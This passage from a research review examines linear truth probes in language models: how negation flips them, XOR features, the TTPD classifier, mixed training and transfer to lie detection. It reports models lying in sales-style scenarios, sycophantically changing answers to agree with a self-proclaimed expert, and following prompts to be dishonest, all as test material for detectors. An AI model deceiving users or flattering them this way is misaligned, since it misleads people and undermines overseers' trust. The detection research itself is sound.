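Probes trained on the "likely" dataset did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those in which probable statements tend to be false. So the models have a direction for probable text, and it reverses as t_P does. But these probes did poorly on average, and Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models also represent information about truth that goes beyond plausibility. Likelihood therefore can't explain the whole truth signal, though it could still be a component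 of t_P.

They also tried to change the model's answers by adding a probe's direction to its activations. The prompt contained two labelled Spanish translations and then an unlabelled one, and they added the direction at the end of the unlabelled statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from "likely" scored 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the direction from cities. In the opposite experiment, which made true statements look false, the "likely" direction scored 0.54 and the cities direction scored 0.90.

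Marks and Tegmark don't have a firm explanation for why the "likely" direction worked so well. They point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in this dataset. The experiment therefore can't show whether the direction represents truth or probability.

Likelihood doesn't easily explain the results for number comparisons. Neither "larger than" nor "smaller than" contains a negation, so we might expect a model that knows the order of the numbers to favour true endings after both. Probability would then correlate positively with truth in both datasets, and the directions wouldn't be opposite. But Marks and Tegmark don't report those correlations, and a model could instead prefer small numbers after either phrase.

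Marks and Tegmark describe the general problem without specifying a feature. Suppose that f⁺ correlates with truth in two datasets, while f⁻ correlates with truth in the first and with falsehood in the second. Because both features correlate with truth in the first dataset, a probe trained on it tilts towards f⁻ as well as f⁺. This is the two-direction account in different notation, with f⁺ in place of t_G and f⁻ in place of t_P. It also explains why they expected training on a dataset together with its opposite to help.

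### A habit of combining features

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The counterpart's truth is the XOR of "is true" and "contains 'not'", so t_P could be one example of a general tendency of language models to represent such combinations.

Rohin Shah, who criticised contrast-consistent search with Farquhar, had suggested that models often do this. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) tried to prove him wrong but ended up agreeing. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements in cities and their negations in neg_cities, and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the full stop.

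Probes can find the XOR of two features only if the model has computed something beyond the features themselves. If the four combinations of the features are the corners of a square, the XOR groups opposite corners together. No straight line can separate the two pairs, so a line can get at most three corners right, or 75%. But Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on every XOR he tried, including the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'", which has no obvious use.

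Having thousands of dimensions does not alone explain the result. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer exceeded 75%.

If this tendency were strong, any probe could fail as it does on "not" when a feature that was constant in its training data changes, even one unrelated to truth.

In Marks's data, this doesn't always happen. A truth probe trained on statements starting with "Alice:" worked fine on those starting with "Bob:", while one trained on affirmative statements worked much less well on negated ones. The XOR of truth and speaker must therefore be much weaker than t_P. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" was also faint. Among the principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, "not" was on the first, "Alice" on the third, and their XOR only from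 about the sixth onward.

The replies to the post offer several reasons why models might represent XORs at all:

- One commenter, Hoagy, suggested interference. If the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe can detect the XOR from that difference, even though the model never computed it separately. In the two-direction account, t_P is half the difference between t_A and t_N, so any systematic difference between them produces some t_P.
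- Fabien Roger passed artificial data through random networks and found that XORs became detectable by accident only when the input contained many copies of each feature.
- Gwern suggested that early layers compute many combinations because they can't know which ones later layers will need.
- Shah argued that XORs should mostly be fainter than the features they combine, but that a XOR with "not" may be exactly what a model needs to capture the effect of the word.

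Other attempts to find XORs were less successful. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, a probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training. Another commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and got no more than 75%, although probes for each feature alone exceeded 90%.

Interference and a general habit could both explain a short t_P. Neither explains why it was about 1.6 times as long as t_G in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Shah's point about "not" does better, because it gives the model a specific reason to make this combination prominent. But the order of the layers is a problem if truth is one of the ingredients. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P was about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, and a model can't combine truth with polarity before it has computed truth. (Some t_G was already present at that layer, so the order isn't conclusive.)

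The XOR idea fits better in reverse, with t_P as an input and t_G as the combination. Since τ = c × p, a statement's truth is a XOR-type combination of its polarity and its counterpart's truth. Shah made a similar remark about contrast pairs, where truth is formally a XOR even though one would naturally think of it as basic. The matching explanation puts t_P and t_G in the same order.

### "True and contains no negation"

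The feature that Levinstein and Herrmann listed first, "true and contains no negation", fits their results on NegCompanies but not the lower ones on NegFacts. It is 1 for true affirmative statements and 0 for everything else, which can be written as

(1 + τ + p + τ·p) / 4

It therefore contributes equally to t_G, the polarity direction and t_P. On negated statements, the τ and τ·p terms cancel, so the predicted AUROC is 0.5.

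The near-total flips in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are much further from that prediction than the NegFacts results are. A feature of this kind may contribute to some collapses, but something else must cause the flips.

### Could t_G be a mixture too?

If t_A is a sum of two directions, t_G might be too. Kretschmar, the reader who suggested this to Bürger, gave the XOR of "is true" and "is in French" as an example of a feature t_G might contain.

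The algebra is the same as for negation. Let q be +1 for English text and −1 for French, and suppose that activations contain τ·t₀ + τ·q·t_L. In a training set with only English statements, q is always 1, and the fitted general direction is

t_G = t₀ + t_L

On French text, true and false statements would separate along t₀ − t_L instead. If t_L were longer than t₀, the supposedly general direction would flip, whatever the angle between the two vectors, and English data alone would not reveal the problem.

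Kretschmar's other example was a feature that combines "is true" with "is the end of a sentence". Bürger had some evidence on this, because t_G also worked when statements ended in an exclamation mark or a quotation mark instead of a full stop. He also doubted whether elementary features exist at all. Marks's transfer from Alice to Bob gives some reassurance about another feature, the named speaker, but each test covers only the feature it varies.

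### What a toy model implies

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, study how a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects whether the first attribute is correct can therefore adjust how confidently it predicts the second.

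The model learned the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the signal arises in a simplified version of the model. This version adds the attribute it predicts from the subject and subtracts the observed attribute. If the two match, they cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. Normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges what remains in the shorter ones, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

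These sequences contain no "not", so the toy model makes no direct prediction about negated text, but its mechanism suggests one. The signal depends on whether the observed attribute matches the predicted one. If a language model still predicts "France" after "Paris is not in", the match would be strongest when the statement is false, and a negated statement would get the truth value of its affirmative counterpart, as it does along t_P. In the toy world, the true attribute is also the most frequent one, so the toy model can't be used to distinguish matching from likelihood.

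Training gives models a reason to learn t_G instead. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking how reliable a text is helps a model predict it. A reliable text contains true negated statements as well as correct pairs of subjects and attributes. A model trained on ordinary text would therefore benefit from correcting the match signal for "not".

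Their evidence from real text is less helpful here. In 2,913 news articles, the probability that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" was 0.0009, about twice what chance would give. But that label marks an event that the text presents as not having happened. "The troops did not attack" can be a true sentence about a "false" event, so the statistic is closer to measuring the truth of the sentence's affirmative counterpart than the truth of the sentence itself.

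It is also unclear how far the mechanism applies to full-sized models. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the truth signal emerged gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation creates it.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

In cities and neg_cities, the main candidates nearly coincide. Separating them requires statements on which they disagree. The table shows which member of each pair should score higher along t_P, with the direction fitted on ordinary statements beforehand:

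| Pair | Counterpart's truth | Text likelihood | XOR of "is true" and "contains 'not'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A whale is not a fish" / "A whale is not a mammal" | second | first | second |
| "It is not true that Paris is not in France" / "It is not true that Paris is not in Australia" | first | uncertain | second |
| "Paris, France" / "Paris, Australia", as entries in a list | first | first | neither |

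The whale statements test likelihood because people have a reason to write the true one. The double negations distinguish the counterpart's truth from the XOR. Removing both negations gives the counterpart "Paris is in France", which is true, but the XOR is "no" because the original statement is true and contains "not". This test is useful only in models whose answers show they can handle double negation. The list entries make no explicit claim, so if the direction separates them, that would favour matching or likelihood over anything computed from a statement's truth.

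A researcher could add speakers to the statements, as Marks did, and measure the direction for the XOR of truth and speaker at every layer. Its length would give a baseline for the general habit. If t_P were much longer at every layer, the habit could account for only a small part of t_P.

An intervention could show whether and how the model uses t_P. Marks and Tegmark's experiment used affirmative statements, for which all the explanations predict the same effect, but their predictions differ for negated statements. If early layers store the truth of the affirmative counterpart and later layers apply the "not", then pushing an early activation along t_P should make the model more likely to call an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. If later layers use t_P as direct evidence of truth, the push should move both answers towards "true". If t_P is only a by-product, the push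 should have little effect on either answer.

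## Does training on both affirmative and negated statements fix the probe?

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate t_G from t_P, so the obvious fix is to train it on negated statements too. This worked well in some studies but poorly in one, and a likely reason is that that study's training data contained very few negated statements.

### A few hundred negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the repair on the probes that had failed on NegFacts and NegCompanies. For the new test on NegFacts, they trained on all seven affirmative datasets, now including Facts, and on the 550 negated statements in NegCompanies. For the test on NegCompanies, they trained on the same seven datasets and NegFacts. The table compares the resulting accuracies with the earlier ones:

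| Layer | NegFacts, affirmative training | NegFacts, mixed training | NegCompanies, affirmative training | NegCompanies, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| 56 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 52 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, and no result remained below chance. But accuracy on NegFacts was still far below the 0.81 to 0.83 that the earlier probes reached on Facts. Levinstein and Herrmann took this as further evidence that the original probes had not found a representation of truth. They accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but they are more worried that a supervised probe may always fail on some kind of statement missing from its training data.

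Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data along with negated statements. A probe might now be trained on "The earth orbits the sun", labelled true, before being tested on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". This could help, since the fact is no longer new to the probe, but it could also hurt. If the two sentences have similar activations, a probe that has memorised the first label will tend to wrongly give the second sentence the same one. Without a run that adds only the negated statements, it is hard to tell how much they helped.

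### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model, layer, token and type of probe the same. They trained some probes on cities alone and others on both cities and neg_cities. They also trained some on "larger than" statements alone and others on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. They then tested each probe on their other datasets.

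Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy in both cases. For cities, most of the gain came from one test set, the negated Spanish translations. Training on negated statements about cities made the probes more accurate on negated statements about vocabulary. Adding neg_cities also doubled the training data, but more data alone would be unlikely to produce a gain so concentrated in one test set.

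More surprisingly, training on "smaller than" as well as "larger than" comparisons improved accuracy on other datasets, although neither set of comparisons contains "not" or closely resembles the test sets. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on both comparisons exceeded 95% accuracy on affirmative statements about Spanish translations, with every probing method Marks and Tegmark used. This fits their view that training on opposites cancels features whose correlation with truth reverses between them, which can help a probe even if its training data never includes the word "not".

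Training on both affirmative and negated statements failed in at least one case, and the failure is unexplained. In the 70B model, a difference-of-means probe trained on cities and neg_cities performed poorly, though the same method did well with the two number comparisons.

Training on opposites had mixed effects when Marks and Tegmark used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about Spanish translations. Each cell shows the effect, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete switch, before and after they added the opposite statements to the training data:

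| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities, then with neg_cities | difference of means | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.58 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.95 |
| cities, then with neg_cities | logistic regression | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| "larger than", then with "smaller than" | difference of means | 0.71 → 0.26 | 0.79 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 1.01 → 1.03 |
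| "larger than", then with "smaller than" | logistic regression | 0.28 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.13 | 0.61 → 0.54 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

Adding neg_cities to the training data strengthened every effect. Adding "smaller than" statements sharply weakened the effects in the 13B model, even though it made the probes more accurate on the same translations. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and left it unexplained.

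The length of the direction may explain this. For a difference-of-means probe, the intervention added exactly the gap between the average true and average false activation. In the 13B model, the two number comparisons separated along nearly opposite directions, so pooling them cancels most of that gap and leaves a short t_G. A short direction can still rank statements well, but adding it moves the activations less. In the 70B model, both comparisons separated along the same direction, so little would cancel, and the effects hardly changed.

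### How many negated statements are enough?

The two-direction account makes it possible to work out what a given mixture does to a difference-of-means probe. Let q be the share of training statements that are negated, and suppose that half the statements of each polarity are true. Including the polarity direction d, the true statements have the average activation

(1 − q)(μ + d + t_G + t_P) + q(μ − d + t_G − t_P) = μ + (1 − 2q)·d + t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

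The false statements have the same average except that the signs of the last two terms are reversed. Half the difference between the two averages is the probe's direction:

θ = t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

θ no longer contains the polarity direction. If the training set has no negated statements, θ is the affirmative truth direction, t_G + t_P. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P also cancels, so θ is t_G.

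The probe ranks negated statements correctly on average if θ·t_N is positive. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, that product is

θ·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − (1 − 2q)·|t_P|²

and it is positive when

q > ½(1 − |t_G|² / |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the right-hand side is negative and the training set needs no negated statements. This happens in the middle layers of some models, where probes trained only on affirmative statements also work on negated ones. As t_P gets longer relative to t_G, the required share of negated statements approaches one half.

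In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where |t_P|² was about 2.4 times |t_G|², the required share is ½(1 − 1/2.4), or about 0.29. The table shows how closely the probe would line up with the affirmative and negated truth directions at that ratio:

| Share of negated statements | Cosine with t_A | Cosine with t_N | Expected result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.41 | flips |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | −0.38 | flips |
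| 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.31 | flips |
| 0.29 | 0.91 | 0 | collapses |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.27 | transfers |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | transfers |

Adding a small number of negated statements to the training set therefore has almost no effect. If they made up more than about 71% of the set, the probe would rank negated statements correctly but would rank false affirmative statements above true ones.

The share of negated statements needed in the training data also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is roughly 0.37 at layer 7, calculated from the variance shares that Poulis and colleagues measured. At layer 12, where t_G and t_P were balanced, any share above zero should be enough.

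In Levinstein and Herrmann's test on NegFacts, the training data contained 16,084 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones. This 3% share of negations would be enough for a difference-of-means probe only if t_P were at most about 3% longer than t_G. At the ratio found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, they would have needed about 6,600 negations, or to count each of the 550 about twelve times.

This calculation is only an illustration. Levinstein and Herrmann used a neural network with several layers, which can treat negated statements differently from affirmative ones and isn't limited to a single direction. Their results also improved more than the table would predict for a share of 3%. Nobody has measured t_G and t_P in LLaMA 30b.

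The formula doesn't apply directly to logistic regression either. A difference of means weights every statement equally, while logistic regression depends mainly on the statements it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. If one direction separates all the true statements from all the false ones, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights will eventually find such a direction, however few of the statements are negated. In practice, training often stops early or includes a penalty, and then mistakes on 3% of the data may add too little to the loss to change the result. The same could be true of Levinstein and Herrmann's network, since Azaria and Mitchell's original recipe made only five passes over the data and Levinstein and Herrmann don't mention changing that.

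The assumption that truth is balanced within each polarity matters too. If 60% of the affirmative statements are true but only 40% of the negated ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the direction becomes t_G + 0.2·d. The probe then tends to give every negated statement a lower score. If d is at right angles to the two truth directions, this shift doesn't change the ranking within either polarity, but it can put true negated statements below false affirmative ones.

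### TTPD

Instead of balancing the data, a researcher can tell the fitting procedure which statements are negated. Bürger and colleagues do this in their classifier, TTPD, which works in four steps:

1. Use least squares to fit t_G and t_P to labelled affirmative and negated statements. Keep t_G and discard t_P.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts each statement's polarity from its activation. Its weights give the polarity direction.
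3. Measure how far each activation lies along t_G and along the polarity direction. This reduces thousands of numbers to two.
4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from those two numbers.

The second number is useful because "not" may shift the scores along t_G. In this invented example, the shift makes false affirmative statements score the same as true negated ones:

| Kind of statement | Score along t_G | Polarity score | Difference |
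|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| False affirmative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True negated | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| False negated | −1 | −1 | 0 |

No single threshold on the t_G score classifies all four kinds of statement correctly, but a threshold of 1 on the difference does. Removing t_P in the first step prevents a flip, while the polarity score moves the threshold.

That first step works for any share of negated statements, apart from noise. Least squares gives t_P its own label, τ × p, so an imbalance between polarities no longer adds t_P to the estimate of t_G. A regression on truth and polarity without their product would again produce t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes its version of TTPD as a regression on just those two labels, which gives the same t_G if half the statements are negated. This version then classifies each statement by the sign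 of its score along t_G, without the polarity score. On Gemma-2-9B, under instructions to deceive, this direction had an AUROC of 0.98.

Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) explains that they made the negated statements by inserting "not" into every affirmative one. Four of their six affirmative datasets are subsets of Azaria and Mitchell's data, and the other two, on cities and Spanish translations, come from Marks and Tegmark.

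Bürger's summary of the work reports that TTPD is 94% accurate on simple true and false statements, but it doesn't give separate figures for affirmative and negated statements. If half the test statements were negated, TTPD must have been at least 88% accurate on those, so it can't have reversed its labels or fallen to chance on them.

The more difficult test used 52 scenarios in which a model might lie, for example while selling something. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2024) created them in *How to Catch an AI Liar* for a detector that asks a suspected liar unrelated questions. According to the notes published with Bürger and colleagues' code, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies for the new test, and Bürger labelled each one by hand as a lie or an honest answer.

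| Classifier | Accuracy on the 52 scenarios | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 95 ± 2% | Bürger's summary |
| "Linear classifier" | 93.8 ± 1.5% | slides for the NeurIPS conference, December 2024 |
| Logistic regression | 79 ± 8% | Bürger's summary |
| Contrast-consistent search | 73 ± 12% | Bürger's summary |

Bürger and colleagues don't name the classifier in their slides, but it is presumably TTPD. If each scenario supplies one reply, the two figures differ by less than one reply, which is unimportant. The lead over logistic regression is about eight replies, which is substantial, though it comes from a small test on one model.

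The scenarios are also a poor test of whether TTPD handles negation better than logistic regression. They differ from the training statements in length, format and purpose, and any of these differences could have caused the gap.

### Is TTPD necessary?

*Truth is Universal* presents TTPD as more robust than ordinary probes, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* left it out of the main experiments for two reasons. First, t_A and t_G should be closer together in more capable models, which would leave TTPD little to correct. Second, on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, TTPD's outputs looked much like those of a difference-of-means probe.

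The formula for θ may explain that resemblance more simply. The probes in the BoolQ experiment were trained on both affirmative and negated statements. If there were equal numbers of each, the difference of means was already t_G, the truth direction that TTPD finds. The two methods should then behave similarly even in a model where t_A and t_G are far apart. TTPD has a clear advantage over a difference of means only when the training set has unequal numbers of affirmative and negated statements or when "not" shifts the scores.

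TTPD did only moderately well in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, where Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their data had nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements on cities, medicines and word definitions. TTPD's scores dropped further when they trained it on one topic and tested it on another.

These results don't show that TTPD failed on negation, because the overall scores combine any errors caused by "not" with errors on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A good classifier should label such statements neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a rule that let TTPD abstain, but binary probes of this kind often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false.

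*Social Priors* better shows how little data the method can need. It fitted t_G for Qwen3-32B on 708 affirmative and 708 negated statements, all about cities or Spanish words. Its perfect AUROCs may have been measured on the statements used for fitting, but on 200 held-out statements, t_G had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models. With a threshold that misclassified 1% of false statements as true, it correctly classified a median of only half the true ones.

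So 550 negated statements are not necessarily too few in absolute terms. Levinstein and Herrmann's negations were more varied than those in *Social Priors*, which follow two templates, and were probably harder to learn from. Their probes were also trained on about 29 affirmative statements for every negated one, while the *Social Priors* probe was trained on equal numbers of each.

### Other differences between the studies

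The share of negated statements is only one of several differences between the studies:

| | Levinstein and Herrmann | Marks and Tegmark | Bürger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA 30b | LLaMA-2, 7B to 70B | mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Layer | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 | 15 of 40 in the 13B model | 12 of 32 |
| Token | last word | full stop | last token, usually the full stop |
| Probe | neural network | linear | TTPD |
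| Share of negated training statements | about 3% in the NegFacts test | 0 or 50% | 50% |
| Negated training statements | varied wording | one template | five sets with templates, one varied |

The choice of token is unlikely to matter much, but the choice of layer could. Levinstein and Herrmann read activations from the last layers of LLaMA 30b, whereas the successful studies read them from the first half of the network. If t_G was weak in those last layers, no mixture of training statements would have produced a good linear probe there.

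Unlike a linear probe, a neural network probe can represent the rule "reverse the answer if there is a 'not'". But it can also learn that rule only for statements about companies, or memorise individual statements, and 550 examples do little to favour the general rule. A linear probe can fit fewer patterns, so what it learns from negated statements about cities is more likely to carry over to negated statements about translations.

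Matching each statement with its negation makes the fix more reliable. In cities and neg_cities together, every city-country combination appears in one true statement and one false one. Any feature that depends only on the city and the country, such as how closely they are associated, therefore has exactly the same average among true and false statements, so it doesn't affect the difference of means. With unrelated affirmative and negated statements, these averages match only approximately. Levinstein and Herrmann's training data contained matched pairs only for the 550 companies statements.

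Marks and Tegmark's comparison is the best evidence that the mixture itself matters, because they kept everything else in the table the same. But they tested only training sets with 0 or 50% negated statements. The 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here also used fixed mixtures, so none of them shows at what share the fix begins to work. Training the same probe on a range of shares from 0 to 50%, with the same total number of statements, would show this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference-of-means probe should stop flipping at about 29%, while the t_G from TTPD should work at much lower shares, as long as there are enough negated statements to estimate it.

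### What a probe needs at minimum

Mixed training can only select a direction that already exists, so the model must have a usable t_G at the layer the probe reads. Mixed training may therefore help little in a model like Llama-2-7B, where true and false statements were hardly separated on most topics. The training data also need negated statements with a fair balance of true and false. These must either be numerous enough to offset the influence of t_P or carry polarity labels that the fitting procedure uses. Matched pairs and equal numbers are the simplest way to meet these data requirements without first measuring t_G and t_P. The test should then use negated statements on a topic that was not in the training data and score them separately from affirmative ones.

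The same approach can help with other misleading correlations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on one of several datasets about lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means they tended to score false statements above true ones, even without a change in polarity. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

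But a probe can still rely on any correlation that its training mixture leaves intact. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a lie detector on affirmative facts and their negations, but added another kind of example because they expected the probe to rely on how likely an answer was or whether it followed instructions. They told the model to give the opposite of the correct answer to yes-no questions about the symbols of chemical elements. Following the instruction then meant saying something false, so the probe could no longer use instruction-following as a sign of honesty in those examples.

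## Does the repaired direction track truth more generally?

Training on both affirmative and negated statements can produce a direction that still separates true from false when a statement contains "not". That direction may track truth, or something else that matches truth in both kinds of statement. To find out which, researchers have to vary something other than negation.

### Denying a claim in other words

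The smallest change is to deny the claim in a different way. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) distinguishes sentential negation (words like "not" and "no"), affixal negation (prefixes like "un-" and "dis-"), and implicit negation (no negating word). For example, "Paris lies outside Australia" implicitly denies that Paris is in Australia.

None of the truth-probe studies discussed here reports separate results for affixal, implicit or double negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* lists its reliance on simple "not" as a limitation. The nearest evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who got better results by training on both "larger than" and "smaller than". But this doesn't show how well a direction found with "not" would work on new pairs of opposites, such as "alive" and "dead".

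Tests of double negation would need carefully chosen statements, because two negations don't always cancel. Someone who is "not unhappy" may not be happy. Statements about a city's location avoid the problem, since a city that is not outside France is in France.

### A premise marked "incorrect"

The text before a statement can also contain a denial. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis. One premise described a picture of four children playing in water, and the hypothesis was that the children were wet. The premise and hypothesis each ended with the description labeled "correct" or "incorrect".

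The probes had seen hypotheses with both endings in training, so their data covered both polarities in that sense. But none of the training premises was marked "incorrect". The table shows the average probability that probes on Llama2-7b gave to hypotheses that follow from the premise:

| Dataset | Probe | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
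| School science | difference of means | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Picture descriptions | logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Picture descriptions | difference of means | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

A supporting premise should raise the probability, and denying it should remove the increase. Denial removed most of the increase on the science questions, but nearly 80% of it remained on the picture descriptions.

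The probes made larger errors about pictures the model had never seen than about science facts, which it may have learned. A model that knew a premise was true could reasonably ignore the word "incorrect", but that would explain the science errors better than the picture errors. The problem also isn't only in the probes, because when the model itself was asked about the pictures, it gave the hypotheses an average probability of 0.57 after an affirmed premise and 0.58 after a denied one.

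Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often changed the output about as much as the real premise did.

### Does the model use the direction?

Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations at the end of affirmed premises in Llama2-13b, pushing them towards "false" along each probe's direction. The probes then gave probabilities up to about 10 percentage points lower to hypotheses that followed from the premise, and higher probabilities to hypotheses that contradicted it. So a premise's position along the direction influences the positions of later sentences. They measured this with the same probes, however, rather than with the model's answers.

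Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how moving the activation along a direction affects the model's output. They moved it just before the end of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and compared the change in the log probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations for TTPD's truth direction, which was fitted on both polarities, and 0.16 for the difference of means.

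This is good evidence that a direction fitted on both polarities can affect what a model writes. But the gap between the two methods is puzzling, because with nearly balanced data they should find almost the same truth direction. Differences in the layers or implementation might explain the gap.

### When the lie comes earlier

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested truth probes on conversations that continue after a lie. They trained the probes on the affirmative and negated statements that Bürger and colleagues had collected, and built conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. Each test conversation covered a topic missing from the training data.

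In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, the probes transferred well to short conversations that ended with the lie, but very poorly when small talk followed it. TTPD had the same problem, and so did probes trained on short conversations instead of bare statements. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, so a shifted threshold can't explain the poor transfer.

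They suspected that the last token carried less information about the lie once the conversation had moved on. To test this, they ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether it contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones but slightly reduced transfer among the short formats. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from ending every conversation the same way.

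These failures show that even a probe that handles "not" can fail when it reads a token too far from the claim. The direction may still be correct at the point where the assistant lies.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

To handle statements about invented things, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, for "true", "false" and "neither", on both affirmative and negated statements. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of a single axis, the "true" and "false" probes would point in opposite directions.

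Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 when both lie on a single axis and 2 when they are fully independent. With their best method, it averaged 1.93 across 16 models, so the directions did not share a single axis. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related signals, not opposites.

There may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Suppose that true statements average t, false ones average −t, and statements with invented names average u, where u reflects how unfamiliar the names are. With equal numbers of each, the difference-of-means directions are

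true against the rest: t − ½(−t + u) = 1.5t − 0.5u

false against the rest: −t − ½(t + u) = −1.5t − 0.5u

Both directions point away from unfamiliar names, so they aren't opposites, even though the true and false statements lie on one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a different kind of probe, but any probe that has to exclude a third group could learn something similar. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to take familiarity seriously. It treated some fictional or invented statements as true, measured how much a model's beliefs changed, and found that their stability was related to familiarity.

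The finding is therefore compatible with a single t_G for ordinary statements. But it means that a low score along t_G isn't enough to call a claim false, because the model may have no information about the claim.

### Different kinds of lies

For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lies.

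In the first kind, which was sycophantic, the model answered a science or mathematics question and then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The second kind came from a prompt asking the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies here, because the user expected false ones. A perfect detector of literal truth would therefore score 0 on this dataset, and a perfect detector of whether the statement met the user's expectation would score 1. The actual score was 0.55, which is not close to either.

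Their training data contained negated statements, but the polarities weren't balanced. Apart from the ethical judgments, Ying and colleagues started with true claims and made false ones by inserting a "not", changing a number or swapping a term. A claim with an inserted "not" was therefore always false. Suppose that a share q of the false claims contains "not" and none of the true claims does. With d as the polarity direction, the difference of means gives

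θ = t_G + (1 − q)·t_P + q·d

If a third of the false claims are negated, the probe keeps two-thirds of t_P and picks up a third of d. This is only a guide, because Ying and colleagues used logistic regression. The training data had no true negated statements, so these results don't directly test the repaired direction.

Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on all the datasets together as evidence that general truth directions exist even when probes trained on a single dataset fail to find them. But given how the datasets are labeled, a probe that does well on every dataset must rank true statements above false ones in ordinary text and below them when the user has asked for dishonesty, which is closer to a direction for meeting expectations than to one for literal truth.

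In a separate experiment, researchers steered an 8B Llama model along directions extracted from many datasets, including sycophantic lies. Most directions specific to one dataset slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction weakened it. This seems to conflict with the result for TTPD, but the two general directions came from very different data.

Instruction tuning also affects probe transfer to these lies differently from transfer to negated statements. Fine-tuning improved transfer to negated statements in Laubrock's comparison. But in the 70B Llama model, probes trained on facts and logic had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and only 0.62 in the tuned version.

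### Personas with false beliefs

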